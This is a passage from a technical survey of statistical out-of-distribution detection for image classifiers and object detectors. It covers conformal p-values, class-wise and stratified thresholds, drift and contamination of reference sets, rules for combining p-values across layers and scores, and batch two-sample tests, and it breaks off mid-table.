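The proof of validity carries over to each predicted class, provided that reference inputs are also grouped by predicted class and not by their true labels. Whether detection improves is another matter. The likelihood ratio for a score and a predicted class together is

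$$\frac{p_{out}(s, c)}{p_{in}(s, c)} = \frac{P_{out}(c)}{P_{in}(c)} \times \frac{p_{out}(s \mid c)}{p_{in}(s \mid c)}$$

A class-conditional p-value leaves out the first factor. If a network labels half of all OOD inputs "cat" but only a tenth of ID inputs, the label is itself evidence that an input is OOD. Comparing the input only with ID inputs labeled "cat" discards that evidence. A shared null distribution does not use the class at all, so neither approach is optimal in general.

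Splitting the reference set by class also leaves fewer inputs for each threshold. If a thousand reference inputs are divided evenly among ten classes, each class gets a hundred, and the standard deviation of the false alarm rate within a class rises from 0.7 to 2.2 percentage points. With a hundred classes, each gets ten, which is too few to flag anything at the 5% level. ImageNet has a thousand classes, so flagging inputs at that level in every class requires at least 19,000 reference inputs, 19 per class.

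The predicted class causes a further difficulty, because it is wrong for every input from an unknown class. This does not affect the false alarm rate, which concerns ID inputs only, but it makes power depend on an accident. An unfamiliar animal with an uncertainty of 0.10 raises an alarm if the network happens to call it a car and passes if the network calls it a cat. One alternative groups the reference inputs by true class, computes a p-value against every class and keeps the largest. The largest can't be smaller than the p-value for the input's true class, which is valid, so the test is valid without any prediction. It is also conservative, since an OOD input must look extreme for all classes at once. (Haroush and colleagues use class-conditional null distributions too, within a method that combines many statistics.)

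### Class-wise thresholds in experiments

*Class-wise Thresholding for Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Guarrera, Jin and colleagues, 2021) compares one threshold for all inputs with a separate threshold for each predicted class, both set to accept 95% of ID inputs. The table shows four of the paper's seven networks, with maximum logit as the score. The false alarm column gives the lowest and highest class rates under the shared threshold, and FPR95 is an average over many OOD datasets.

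| ID data | Classes | False alarms, one threshold | FPR95, one threshold | FPR95, class-wise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 2.5% to 8.8% | 39% | 42% |
| Traffic signs | 43 | 0% to 24.1% | 33% | 35% |
| CIFAR-100 | 100 | 0% to 16.2% | 73% | 71% |
| ImageNet | 1,000 | 0% to 27.1% | 57% | 65% |

When all classes share one threshold, more than a quarter of the images in some ImageNet classes are falsely flagged as out-of-distribution, while other classes have no false alarms. Setting a separate threshold for each class brought the false alarm rates of the CIFAR-10 classes to between 5.0% and 5.1%.

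The spread in that last result is too small for rates measured on new images. CIFAR-10 has about 1,000 test images per class, so chance alone should give the measured rates a standard deviation of about 0.7 points, but the reported one is 0.03. The thresholds were probably set on the same images used to measure the rates. On new images, the class-wise rates would vary as the Beta distribution predicts. With 50 reference images per ImageNet class, for example, their standard deviation would be 2.7 points.

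Guarrera and colleagues call the loss in detection slight and well worth it. That seems right for CIFAR-10, but on ImageNet the test misses eight more OOD inputs in every hundred, plausibly because unfamiliar images tend to be assigned to classes whose logits are weak even for ID images, where a separate threshold is more lenient. The effect also varies with the score. On traffic signs, class-wise thresholds lowered the FPR95 of MSP from 50% to 40% but raised that of a nearest-neighbour detector from 49% to 61%.

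Their main argument concerns label shift, a change in how common the classes are. With a shared threshold, the overall false alarm rate is

$$\sum_c P(c) \times \text{false alarm rate of class } c$$

and it moves whenever the mix $P(c)$ moves. For the CIFAR-10 network it could end up anywhere between 2.5% and 8.8%. An attacker could exploit this by sending many images of the worst class, until the operators stop trusting the alarms. If every class has a rate of 5%, the mix no longer matters.

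This protection is only approximate when the classes are predicted. Images predicted as cats include some misclassified dogs, which tend to have higher uncertainty. If dogs become more common, they make up a larger share of the images predicted as cats, and the false alarm rate in that group goes up.

### Abstaining by default

Dziedzic, Rabanser and colleagues (2022) reverse the usual hypotheses in *p-DkNN*. Their null hypothesis is that the network should abstain, and the system accepts an input only when there is enough evidence against that null. A type I error is then accepting an OOD input. This follows Neyman–Pearson classification, which bounds the more dangerous error and tolerates more of the other. In the terms of the earlier sections, they aim to guarantee power and accept whatever false alarm rate results.

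For each layer of a network, the method finds the reference inputs nearest to the new input and groups their distances by class. It then uses an analysis of variance to test whether the average distances differ between classes. If they do, it runs a t-test on each pair of classes to check whether the input is significantly closer to one than to the other. The method averages the resulting p-values over layers and classes, with a correction, and accepts the input if some class has a small enough p-value. It also rejects inputs that lie too far outside the convex hull of the predicted class, which is the smallest convex region containing that class's reference points.

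The trouble is that no reference sample of OOD inputs exists, so the null distribution has to come from an assumption. The t-tests assume that an input deserving rejection is about equally far from several classes. This describes inputs between the classes and misses those that are far from everything but closest to one class. An experiment with three two-dimensional Gaussian clusters shows the difference. When OOD points lay far out beyond one cluster, the p-values rejected none of them, and the convex hull rejected all of them. For points between the clusters, inconclusive p-values accounted for 53% of rejections. The nominal level therefore does not bound the share of OOD inputs that the t-tests accept. (The distances also come from the nearest neighbours, chosen for being close, and not from the independent samples that a t-test assumes.)

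Results on real images were mixed. Dziedzic and colleagues set each method to accept the same share of ID inputs, between 89% and 96% depending on the dataset. With clothing pictures as ID data, p-DkNN accepted 16% of handwritten digits, while a threshold on softmax confidence accepted 75%. With the datasets swapped, p-DkNN accepted 17% of clothing pictures and the confidence threshold accepted 7%. A strict version of p-DkNN rejected 10% of ID digits, although the network classifies about 99% of ID digits correctly, so Dziedzic and colleagues loosened several of the method's safeguards.

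### Null distributions for boxes

The test for object detection by Lee, Park and Kang sorts detected boxes into eight groups, called strata, by four levels of size and by whether the box touches the border of the image. The conformal p-value compares a box only with reference boxes from its own stratum. Size and border contact are more dependable to condition on than a predicted class, because both are available to the detector for unknown objects as well as known ones.

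The table shows the effect on one distance score for a convolutional detector (Faster R-CNN) and a transformer (Deformable DETR). PASCAL-VOC contains everyday photographs and BDD100K contains driving scenes. Each cell gives the AUROC, averaged over two OOD datasets, and the range of false alarm rates across the strata when the nominal rate is 5%.

| Detector and ID data | One null distribution | One per stratum |
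|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN, PASCAL-VOC | 0.742 / 0.05% to 20.1% | 0.918 / 0.8% to 7.4% |
| Faster R-CNN, BDD100K | 0.944 / 0.0% to 36.6% | 0.959 / 2.6% to 5.3% |
| Deformable DETR, PASCAL-VOC | 0.805 / 0.2% to 15.3% | 0.925 / 3.7% to 4.8% |
| Deformable DETR, BDD100K | 0.958 / 2.0% to 19.7% | 0.948 / 3.4% to 7.9% |

The gain on PASCAL-VOC is larger than the gain from most changes of score. It comes entirely from comparisons between boxes in different strata, because the order within each stratum stays the same. Conditioning on size alone is not enough, since it left one stratum with 36.2% false alarms when used with Faster R-CNN on BDD100K.

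In the last row, conditioning lowers the AUROC. Only 2.7% of the ID boxes there touch the border, compared with 31.7% and 33.8% of the boxes in the two OOD datasets. Border contact is therefore evidence that a box is OOD. This evidence is the first factor in the likelihood ratio above, and ranking within strata discards it. The lower AUROC may not matter in practice. The OOD images come from other photograph collections, so a detector that uses border contact partly detects which collection an image came from. An unknown object in front of a car need not touch the border more often than a known one does.

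For Faster R-CNN, the two strata of the largest BDD100K boxes had 68 and 97 reference boxes, too few to flag anything at a nominal 1%. Boxes from the same image also resemble one another, so a reference set's effective size is smaller than its count.

### When the reference set no longer fits

A new camera, a different season or another hospital can change the scores of ordinary ID inputs. Exchangeability then fails, and a larger reference set does not help. If ID scores are Gaussian and rise by one standard deviation after the threshold is fixed, a test with a nominal false-alarm rate of 5% flags 25.9% of ID inputs. If the scores fall, false alarms become rarer, but the threshold is stricter than intended and the test can lose power.

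Lee, Park and Kang bound the damage. Let $\hat{G}(t)$ be the share of reference scores above $t$, and $G(t)$ the probability that a current ID input scores above $t$. Then

$$\text{false alarm rate} \leq \alpha + \sup_t \big( G(t) - \hat{G}(t) \big)$$

At most a share $\alpha$ of the reference scores lies above the threshold, so any excess over $\alpha$ must come from the gap between the two curves. The bound does not assume exchangeability, but measuring the gap requires current inputs known to be ID.

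They checked the false alarm rates because their reference boxes came from the images that had trained the detector, which usually risks too many false alarms. On fresh ID images, for false alarm levels up to 10%, the largest gap in any stratum was 5.2 points, compared with 49.1 points for a single null distribution. They also checked the rates at three levels in each stratum against the range that exchangeable references would allow. No rate was above its range and 23 of 93 were below it, so the test was, if anything, too cautious.

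The alarm rate alone can't distinguish drift in the ID scores from the arrival of OOD inputs. Suppose the share of flagged inputs rises from 5% to 12.6%. A shift of half a standard deviation in the ID scores would produce this rise, and so would a stream in which 8% of inputs are OOD and the test flags them all. Somebody has to look at a sample of the flagged inputs and judge whether they are ID.

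Reference sets can also contain unnoticed OOD inputs. *Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data* (2025) finds that this usually makes the test too conservative. Suppose 50 of 1,000 reference inputs are OOD, all 50 score higher than any ID input, and the nominal level is 2%. Every ID input then has at least 50 reference scores above its own, so its p-value is at least 0.05 and the test never raises a false alarm. But the test detects a new OOD input of the same kind only if that input outscores at least 31 of the 50 contaminants, which happens with probability 20/51, or 39%. With a clean reference set, the test would detect every such input.

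Contaminants that score lower than ID inputs instead raise the false alarm rate, but only slightly. If they make up a share $\varepsilon$ of the reference set, the rate rises from the nominal $\alpha$ to at most about $\alpha/(1-\varepsilon)$, which is 5.3% when $\alpha$ and $\varepsilon$ are both 5%.

Deleting the highest reference scores as a precaution is riskier than leaving them in. If the reference set was clean, removing its top 5% and then setting a 5% threshold on the rest produces a false alarm rate of 9.75%.

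## Combining several statistics into one test

Every statistic misses some OOD inputs, and which ones it misses usually depends on the statistic. Many detectors therefore compute several statistics for each input, from different layers of a network or with different formulas, and combine them into one decision. Combining them requires a rule for inputs that are extreme in one statistic and ordinary in the others. The combined test must also keep its intended false alarm rate even though the statistics may be dependent, since they are all computed from the same input.

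### Why scores become p-values first

Raw scores can have very different scales. If one score has a standard deviation of 5 on ID inputs and another has 0.05, their sum depends almost entirely on the first, even when only the second separates ID from OOD inputs. Dividing each score by its standard deviation puts them on the same scale, but their distributions can still have different shapes. A Gaussian score lies more than three standard deviations above its mean for 0.13% of ID inputs, and an exponentially distributed score does so for 1.8%, so the same standardised value is much stronger evidence when the score is Gaussian. A p-value of 0.01 is equally rare on ID inputs for every score, which is why Reehorst and Schniter convert scores to p-values before combining them.

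An experiment in *A Statistical Framework for Efficient Out of Distribution Detection* (Haroush, Frostig and colleagues, 2021) suggests that putting values on a common scale can matter more than the choice of statistic. A convolutional layer outputs many channels, each a grid of numbers showing how strongly one pattern occurs at each place in the image. The GRAM detector, by Sastry and Oore, uses correlations between channels. A simplified version that added up these correlations without rescaling them had an average power of 54.6% at a 5% false alarm rate. Measuring how far each value lay outside its usual ID range, relative to the limit of that range, raised power to 89.3%. Replacing the correlations with each channel's largest value then raised it only to 91.7%.

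### Rules for combining p-values

Let $p_1, \dots, p_m$ be the p-values of one input, and $p_{(1)} \leq \dots \leq p_{(m)}$ the same values in increasing order. Bonferroni's rule multiplies the smallest by their number:

$$p_{\text{Bonferroni}} = \min(1,\; m\,p_{(1)})$$

The Bonferroni combination multiplies the smallest of the $m$ p-values, $p_{(1)}$, by $m$, and it is valid under any dependence between them. For an ID input, each p-value is at most $\alpha/m$ with probability at most $\alpha/m$, so the probability that at least one of them is this small is at most $\alpha$. For independent p-values, Tippett's version, $1 - (1 - p_{(1)})^m$, is exact and gives nearly the same result when $m\,p_{(1)}$ is small.

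Fisher's rule uses all the p-values:

$$F = -2 \sum_{i=1}^{m} \ln p_i$$

If the p-values are independent and uniform on ID inputs, $F$ has a chi-squared distribution with $2m$ degrees of freedom. Inputs with large values of $F$ count as OOD.

Simes' rule compares each p-value with its rank:

$$p_{\text{Simes}} = \min_{i} \frac{m\,p_{(i)}}{i}$$

The term for $i = 1$ is Bonferroni's, so Simes' p-value is never larger. The Benjamini–Hochberg (BH) procedure decides which of several null hypotheses to reject. It finds the largest $i$ with

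$$p_{(i)} \leq \frac{i\,\alpha}{m}$$

and rejects the hypotheses with the $i$ smallest p-values. If a detector flags an input whenever BH rejects at least one hypothesis, it makes the same decisions as Simes' rule at level $\alpha$.

Stouffer's rule turns each p-value into a standard Gaussian value, $z_i = \Phi^{-1}(1 - p_i)$, and computes $\sum_i z_i / \sqrt{m}$. The table applies these rules to two inputs with five p-values each, treating the p-values as independent.

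| Rule | 0.001, 0.6, 0.7, 0.8, 0.9 | 0.08 five times |
|---|---|---|
| Bonferroni | 0.005 | 0.40 |
| Simes / BH | 0.005 | 0.08 |
| Fisher | 0.094 | 0.005 |
| Stouffer | 0.47 | 0.0008 |

At a 5% false alarm rate, Bonferroni and Simes flag only the first input, while Fisher and Stouffer flag only the second. Fisher's sum for the first input is 16.2, below the 5% threshold of 18.3, because the p-value of 0.001 contributes 13.8 and the other four together add only 2.4. For the second input, the five p-values of 0.08 contribute about 5.1 each, for a total of 25.3.

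Bonferroni and Simes therefore suit one strong signal among ordinary values, while Fisher and Stouffer suit many weak signals that point the same way. Suppose there are five independent Gaussian statistics and the false alarm rate is 5%. If one of them shifts by three standard deviations on OOD inputs, Bonferroni has a power of 0.76 and Stouffer 0.38. If all five shift by one standard deviation, Bonferroni has a power of 0.38 and Stouffer 0.72. Choosing a rule, like choosing a score, therefore involves a guess about $p_{out}$, and the Neyman–Pearson lemma applies to both choices.

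### Dependence between statistics from the same input

Fisher's chi-squared distribution requires independent p-values, but statistics from the same network are rarely independent. An extreme case is five copies of one p-value $p$. Then $F = -10 \ln p$, which exceeds 18.3, the threshold for a nominal 5% false alarm rate, whenever $p$ is below 0.16. The test therefore flags 16% of ID inputs. With fifty copies, it flags 29%.

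If the five p-values are copies of a single value $p$, Simes' rule returns $p$ itself, so the false alarm rate stays at 5%. Bonferroni multiplies $p$ by five, which lowers the rate to 1%. Some other kinds of dependence can also push Simes' rule above its nominal level. Multiplying its p-value by $1 + \frac{1}{2} + \dots + \frac{1}{m}$ makes it valid under any dependence. For five p-values the factor is 2.28, which raises the 0.08 in the table to 0.18.

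A better repair for Fisher's rule is to ignore the chi-squared distribution and treat $F$ as a score. The detector computes $F$ for every input in a reference set, then compares a new input's $F$ with those values to get a conformal p-value. This p-value is valid however the components depend on each other, because the proof holds for any fixed function of the input. To keep $F$ fixed, the reference set must exclude the images used to build the individual null distributions. In the example with five copies, recalibration raises the threshold from 18.3 to about 30 and returns the false alarm rate to 5%.

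Recalibration restores the false alarm rate but not the power that dependence costs. If the five Gaussian statistics that each shift by one standard deviation have a correlation of 0.5 with one another, Stouffer's power after recalibration is 0.36 instead of 0.72. With a correlation of 1, it is 0.26, the power of a single statistic. (Bergamin and colleagues could use Fisher's rule to good effect because their typicality and score statistics were almost independent.)

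### From channels to layers to one p-value

Haroush and colleagues applied these ideas to every convolutional and fully connected layer of a classifier. Their detector, MaSF, is named after its three reductions: maximum, Simes and Fisher. For a given class, it works as follows:

1. In each channel, take the largest value in the grid.
2. Compare that value with the same channel's values on training images of the class, and compute a two-sided p-value, since a channel can respond too strongly or too weakly.
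3. Combine the p-values of all channels in a layer with Simes' rule.
4. Combine the resulting numbers for all layers with Fisher's rule.
5. Compare the Fisher statistic with its values on held-out images of the class to get the final p-value.

Simes' rule corrects for the number of channels in a layer. Without this correction, large layers would look abnormal because they have more chances to produce an extreme value. Suppose the smallest p-value in a layer is 0.0002, about the lowest that 5,000 training images allow, and no other channel is unusual. In a layer with 64 channels, Simes' rule gives 0.013, which adds 8.7 to Fisher's statistic. In a layer with 512 channels, it gives 0.10, which adds 4.6.

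Average power at a 5% false alarm rate was 96.4% with Simes for channels and Fisher for layers, but 90.1% with the rules swapped. Using the mean of each grid instead of its maximum lowered the 96.4% to 91.1%. Haroush and colleagues infer that signs of abnormality accumulate from layer to layer, while within a layer they appear either in a few channels or in strongly correlated ones.

Another of their experiments supports the correlation explanation. When they kept a random 10% of the channels in each layer, power fell only from 96.4% to 95.2%. If only a few channels contained the evidence, most random selections would miss it.

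#### What the guarantee covers

As in the earlier class-conditional test, keeping the largest p-value over all classes guarantees a false alarm rate of at most $\alpha$. MaSF's experiments use only the predicted class, which is cheaper but has a weaker guarantee:

$$\text{false alarm rate} \leq \alpha \times \text{accuracy} + (1 - \text{accuracy})$$

The bound covers the case where the test flags every misclassified ID image. With 95% accuracy and $\alpha = 5\%$, the bound is 9.75%. Grouping the reference images by predicted class instead of true class would remove the extra term, as with the class-conditional thresholds above.

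The main benchmark results do not have this guarantee because the null distributions came from the training images and the thresholds from the ID test images, as in the competing methods. In a separate experiment, Haroush and colleagues set aside 800 held-out images per class for the final null distribution. The p-values of other ID images were then close to uniform. Average power over twelve combinations of network, ID dataset and OOD dataset was 98.1%, the same as without the held-out images.

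#### Benchmark results

The main comparison covers eighteen pairings, with CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 or house numbers as in-distribution data. The table shows power at a 5% false alarm rate.

| Detector | Average | Lowest |
|---|---|---|
| MSP | 46.7% | 15.0% |
| Mahalanobis, several layers | 86.1% | 41.9% |
| Residual flow, several layers | 89.6% | 48.9% |
| GRAM | 94.9% | 80.4% |
| MaSF | 96.4% | 83.7% |

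The best single-layer version of MaSF averaged 64.7%, so most of MaSF's power comes from combining layers. MaSF was also faster than GRAM. On a small network that took 12.4 milliseconds per image, computing MaSF's statistics took 11.6 milliseconds, while computing GRAM's took 394, about 34 times as long.

GRAM still did better on several DenseNet pairings, for instance 89.3% against 83.7% with CIFAR-100 as ID data and house numbers as OOD data. A DenseNet passes each layer's output to many later layers, so even distant layers have correlated p-values. Haroush and colleagues found that this correlation raises the variance of Fisher's statistic. They tried applying Fisher's rule within groups of weakly correlated layers and Simes' rule across the groups, but the gain was marginal.

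The high averages also depend on how the OOD images were prepared. A DenseNet trained on CIFAR-100 detected 97.2% of scenes from the LSUN collection when the scenes were shrunk to the network's input size, but only 47.8% when they were cropped. Shrinking may leave traces in the pixels that the early layers respond to.

### Different scores with a guarantee for one reference set

*Multiple Testing Framework for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Magesh, Veeravalli and colleagues, 2022) combines different kinds of score as well as scores from different layers. It uses a small example to explain why adding scores is risky. Two independent scores follow $N(0,1)$ on ID inputs, but on OOD inputs one has mean 1 and the other mean −1. Their sum has the same distribution on ID and OOD inputs, so at a 5% false alarm rate it detects only 5% of OOD inputs, while the Benjamini–Hochberg (BH) rule detects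 17%. If both means are 1 on OOD inputs, the sum detects 41% and the BH rule 32%.

Their test computes a conformal p-value for each of $K$ scores and flags the input if, for some $i$,

$$p_{(i)} \leq \frac{i\,\alpha}{K\,C(K)}, \qquad C(K) = (1 + \varepsilon)\left(1 + \frac{1}{2} + \dots + \frac{1}{K}\right)$$

The sum in $C(K)$ allows for any dependence between the scores, and the factor $1 + \varepsilon$ for a reference set that is unrepresentative by chance, which would affect all $K$ p-values because they are computed from the same set. If the reference set is large enough, the guarantee is calibration-conditional, meaning that it holds for the particular set drawn with probability at least $1 - \delta$.

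In the proof, each score's realised false alarm rate at each of the $K$ cut-offs follows the Beta distribution described earlier. With a large enough reference set, it is unlikely that any of these $K^2$ rates is more than $1 + \varepsilon$ times its nominal value, and dividing the cut-offs by $1 + \varepsilon$ cancels the excess.

This protection requires strict cut-offs. With eleven scores, $\varepsilon = 1$ and $\alpha = 10\%$, the test flags an input if its smallest p-value is at most 0.0015 or all eleven are at most 0.017, with intermediate cut-offs for the cases in between. A Bonferroni test with the same kind of guarantee flags any input whose smallest p-value is at most 0.0045. The BH version is more lenient only if at least four of the p-values are small.

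The required reference set also grows quickly with the number of scores. For $\varepsilon = 1$, $\alpha = 10\%$ and $\delta = 10\%$, it must contain about 2,500 inputs for five scores and 10,600 for eleven. The experiments used 5,000, which would require a larger $\varepsilon$ and thus stricter cut-offs. The reference images came from the training data, which the pretrained networks had presumably already seen. Even so, the measured false alarm rates stayed below the nominal level in every setting that Magesh and colleagues checked.

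#### What the combination gained

The eleven scores for a ResNet-34 were Mahalanobis distances from five layers, GRAM scores from five layers, and energy. A DenseNet had nine scores. The table shows the range of power across four OOD datasets at a 10% false alarm rate, with CIFAR-10 as the ID data.

| Statistic | ResNet-34 | DenseNet |
|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis, one layer | 82.8% to 91.0% | 82.8% to 93.0% |
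| GRAM, summed over layers | 92.3% to 96.0% | 80.0% to 90.0% |
| Energy | 73.2% to 81.2% | 42.4% to 96.9% |
| Mahalanobis, layers combined by BH | 87.9% to 98.1% | 93.2% to 96.4% |
| All scores combined by BH | 97.0% to 98.0% | 94.6% to 97.8% |

Combining all the statistics considerably narrows the range of detection rates across out-of-distribution datasets. This is valuable because results for a single statistic on one dataset can be misleading. On the DenseNet, energy detected 96.9% of LSUN scenes but only 42.4% of house numbers, and a test on scenes alone would not have revealed the lower rate.

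Much of the gain comes from using more layers, as it did for MaSF. With the ResNet-34, combining only the Mahalanobis distances detects 96.9% of ImageNet pictures, while combining all eleven scores detects 97.0%. The other scores mainly help on house numbers, where they raise power from 87.9% to 97.1%.

Magesh and colleagues also tried a vote that flags an input if at least half of the scores exceed their thresholds. On the ResNet-34, it detected 81.1% of house numbers, compared with 97.1% for BH. A vote fails when a few scores are extreme and the rest are ordinary, because it ignores how extreme they are. BH beat Bonferroni by a smaller margin, 97.1% to 96.4% on the ResNet-34 and 94.6% to 91.1% on the DenseNet. The factor $C(K)$ has no effect at a fixed false alarm rate, so this comparison is between Simes' rule and the smallest p-value.

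### Combining the scores of contrastive detectors

Contrastive learning trains a network to give similar features to two altered versions of the same image and different features to different images. The CSI detector uses contrastive learning. It rotates each input by 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees, computes three scores for each rotation, and combines the twelve scores with a hand-designed formula of products and weighted sums. Reehorst and Schniter replaced this formula with a test based on Gaussian values $z_i$, as in Stouffer's rule.

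Their model assumes that the $z_i$ are independent with variance 1, that their means are zero on ID inputs, and that every mean is at least $\varepsilon$ on OOD inputs. (This $\varepsilon$ is unrelated to the one above.) Since the OOD means are unknown, the test replaces them with the values that fit the observed scores best and then computes the likelihood ratio. Statisticians call this a generalised likelihood ratio test. Its statistic is a sum of one term per score:

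$$g(z) = \begin{cases} z^2/2 & \text{if } z \geq \varepsilon \\ \varepsilon z - \varepsilon^2/2 & \text{if } z < \varepsilon \end{cases}$$

With $\varepsilon = 0.25$, the value used in the experiments, a score with $z = 3$ adds 4.5 and one with $z = -3$ subtracts only 0.8. Under Stouffer's rule, the two would cancel. Scores from rotations of the same image are not independent, as the method assumes, but the threshold can still be chosen using a reference set.

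At a 5% false alarm rate, the new rule raised CSI's average power from 80.4% to 81.6% with CIFAR-10 as the in-distribution data and from 75.0% to 84.7% with house numbers. The gains were smaller for a version of CSI that uses class labels, from 82.4% to 82.6% with CIFAR-10 and from 96.9% to 98.0% with house numbers.

Reehorst and Schniter also compared combination rules on 24 scores. With CIFAR-10 as ID data, average AUROC was 0.968 for their rule, 0.967 for both Fisher and Stouffer, 0.956 for Simes and 0.955 for Bonferroni. The first three are practically tied, so the important choice is whether to add up evidence or pick out the smallest p-values. Adding works better here, plausibly because an unfamiliar image tends to look somewhat unusual in all four rotations.

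### Agreement between layers

*Multi-Layer Confidence Scoring for Detection of Out-of-Distribution Samples* (Capelli, de Souza Rosa and colleagues, December 2025) introduces MACS, which puts layers on a common scale without p-values by converting the activity in each layer into a set of class probabilities. MACS first projects a layer's input onto the few directions that most affect its output, using a singular value decomposition of the layer's weights to find them. It then clusters the projected training data with a mixture of Gaussians and uses the labels of the images in each cluster to determine which classes that cluster represents.

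Each layer thus gives its own estimate of a new image's class. Together, the estimates form a map of how the classification develops through the network. The final score compares this map with the typical map for the predicted class. For example, an image that the network classifies as a horse is suspicious if its estimates from the middle layers resemble those of trucks.

Capelli and colleagues report that MACS outperforms existing methods on a convolutional network and a transformer while using a fraction of the computation. They use the same score to detect OOD inputs, misclassified ID inputs and images altered to fool the network. Using one score is convenient, but a user cannot tell from it which of the three problems has occurred. Like scores computed from logits, MACS can miss inputs that are unusual only in directions that barely affect a layer's output.

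### When the best single score wins

Adding statistics that carry no information weakens a test. Suppose one Gaussian statistic shifts by three standard deviations on OOD inputs, and the others are independent of it and do not change. The table shows the power at a nominal 5% false alarm rate as the number of statistics grows.

| Number of statistics | Bonferroni | Stouffer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.91 | 0.91 |
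| 5 | 0.76 | 0.38 |
| 25 | 0.57 | 0.15 |
| 100 | 0.42 | 0.09 |

Bonferroni's correction loses power because its p-value cut-off falls as the number of statistics grows. Stouffer's method loses far more power because it sums the statistics, and the noise in the other statistics overwhelms the signal. A designer who suspects that most of the statistics are useless should therefore avoid summing them.

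Near-OOD inputs can look much like ID inputs to a network's early layers. Photographs of unfamiliar animals, for example, have the same edges, colours and textures as photographs of familiar ones. With CIFAR-100 as ID data and CIFAR-10 as OOD data, MaSF on a ResNet-34 detected 5.7% of the OOD images at a 5% false alarm rate, hardly better than flagging inputs at random. GRAM, which also uses many layers, detected 9.6%, and plain MSP detected 17.6%. On a DenseNet trained on CIFAR-100, however, MaSF detected all images of random noise, while MSP detected none.

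The contrastive detectors can also lose power when scores are combined. With CIFAR-10 as ID data and CIFAR-100 as OOD data, the original class-based score detected 59.8% of OOD images. Combining one such score per rotation lowered this to 57.6%, and using the full set of 24 scores lowered it to 54.3%. When the OOD images were house numbers, however, the 24 scores raised power from 91.9% to 99.3%.

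A combination can also perform poorly because it uses the wrong rule. Magesh and colleagues compared two ways of combining the GRAM scores from the layers of a ResNet-34 trained on CIFAR-100. Summing the scores detected 82.4% of ImageNet pictures and 78.4% of LSUN scenes, while a BH combination of the same scores detected 74.4% and 66.6%. None of the scores was irrelevant, so the sum probably did better because several layers deviated moderately and none deviated strongly, which favours addition.

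Weights can reduce the loss if the designer knows which statistics matter. Haroush and colleagues gave MaSF's final layer 25% of the weight in Fisher's sum instead of 5%. Average power on the near-OOD pairings of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 rose from 17.3% to 23.2%, still below MSP's 27.6%, while the average on the main benchmark fell from 96.7% to 94.2%. When the final layer had half of the weight, power on the ResNet-34 trained on CIFAR-100 fell to zero for every OOD dataset. That layer has 100 channels, and each class has only 500 training images, so the layer's p-values were too coarse to separate ID from OOD inputs.

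The multi-layer Mahalanobis detector originally learned its layer weights from OOD examples. Capelli and colleagues treat the detector as an upper bound when those examples come from the same dataset as the test inputs, and as realistic when they come from a different one. The realistic version can give the most weight to the wrong layers, just as a designer can choose the wrong single score.

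## Testing many inputs together

A deployed network often receives inputs in batches, such as a day's scans from one hospital. We can test whether the whole batch comes from the ID distribution, or try to identify which of its inputs are OOD. The answers can differ. Suppose a score has a standard deviation of 1 on ID inputs. A batch's mean score rises by 0.2 whether every input scores 0.2 higher or a tenth of the inputs score 2 higher and the rest stay the same. A test on the mean is almost equally likely to flag either batch, but only the second contains inputs worth singling out.

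### How power grows with batch size

The mean of $n$ independent scores has a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{n}$, so a shift of $\delta$ in every score moves the mean by $\delta\sqrt{n}$ of its own standard deviations. For Gaussian scores and a one-sided test with a 5% false alarm rate,

$$\text{power} = \Phi(\delta \sqrt{n} - 1.645)$$

| Batch size | Power, shift of 0.2 | Power, shift of 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
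| 1 | 0.07 | 0.06 |
| 10 | 0.16 | 0.07 |
| 100 | 0.64 | 0.13 |
| 400 | 0.99 | 0.26 |
| 1,000 | 1.00 | 0.47 |

A shift half as large requires a batch four times as large for the same power. If only a tenth of the inputs shift, the mean moves a tenth as far, and the test needs roughly a hundred times as many inputs.

The formula assumes independent inputs, and small correlations matter in large batches. If every pair of scores in a batch of 400 has a correlation of 0.01, the variance of the mean is five times what the formula gives, and the false alarm rate is 23% instead of 5%.

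Conformal p-values have a correlation of this kind because they share a reference set. Bates and colleagues show in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* what happens when Fisher's rule combines the p-values of a whole batch. With large samples and a batch $\gamma$ times the size of the reference set, the false alarm rate at a nominal 5% approaches

$$1 - \Phi\left(\frac{1.645}{\sqrt{1+\gamma}}\right)$$

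The false positive rate is 5.8% when the batch is a tenth the size of the reference set, but 20.5% when it is three times the size. A higher critical value corrects the excess false positives.

### Two-sample tests on network outputs

A two-sample test compares the batch directly with a reference set and allows for sampling error in both. One common version applies the Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) test to softmax outputs, separately for each of the $K$ class probabilities. With a Bonferroni correction, the test detects a shift if the smallest of the $K$ p-values is below $0.05/K$, which is 0.005 for ten classes.

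Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares whole feature vectors instead. It uses a kernel $\kappa$, a measure of similarity that is close to 1 for neighbouring vectors and close to 0 for distant ones. If $h, h'$ are the features of two different batch inputs and $r, r'$ those of two different reference inputs, the statistic is

$$\text{MMD}^2 = \text{mean}\,\kappa(h, h') + \text{mean}\,\kappa(r, r') - 2\,\text{mean}\,\kappa(h, r)$$

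When both sets come from the same distribution, the three means are equal on average and the statistic is close to zero. A permutation test supplies the null distribution. It pools the two sets, splits the pool at random many times, and counts how often a split gives a statistic at least as large as the observed one.

Separate KS tests miss changes in how features vary together. Suppose two features are independent on ID data and each is positive half of the time. In a shifted batch they always have the same sign, but each feature's own distribution is unchanged, so no KS test on a single feature can detect the shift. MMD with a Gaussian kernel can detect it given enough data, but its power declines in high dimensions and depends on the kernel's width. If the kernel is much too wide, all similarities are close to 1, and if it is much too narrow, they are all close to 0.

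Neither test can detect differences that the representation has discarded. If a network gives giraffes the same softmax probabilities as horses, a test on those probabilities cannot detect that giraffes have replaced every horse in the batch. Both tests can also flag batches that contain no OOD inputs. For example, a batch of only handwritten zeros differs from MNIST as a whole, although each image is an ordinary digit.

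### An early comparison of representations and tests

Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018), in *Failing Loudly*, compared these tests on several representations of MNIST and CIFAR-10 images. They simulated ten kinds of shift, including noise, rotation, adversarial changes and the removal of images from one class, and varied the share of affected images. They did not run MMD on the largest batches because the computation it needs grows too fast with batch size. The table gives the share of shifted batches that some combinations of test and representation detected at a nominal 5% level.

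| Test and representation | 10 images | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KS, softmax outputs | 19% | 47% | 70% | 79% |
| KS, raw pixels | 3% | 36% | 54% | 72% |
| MMD, untrained autoencoder | 20% | 43% | 61% | – |
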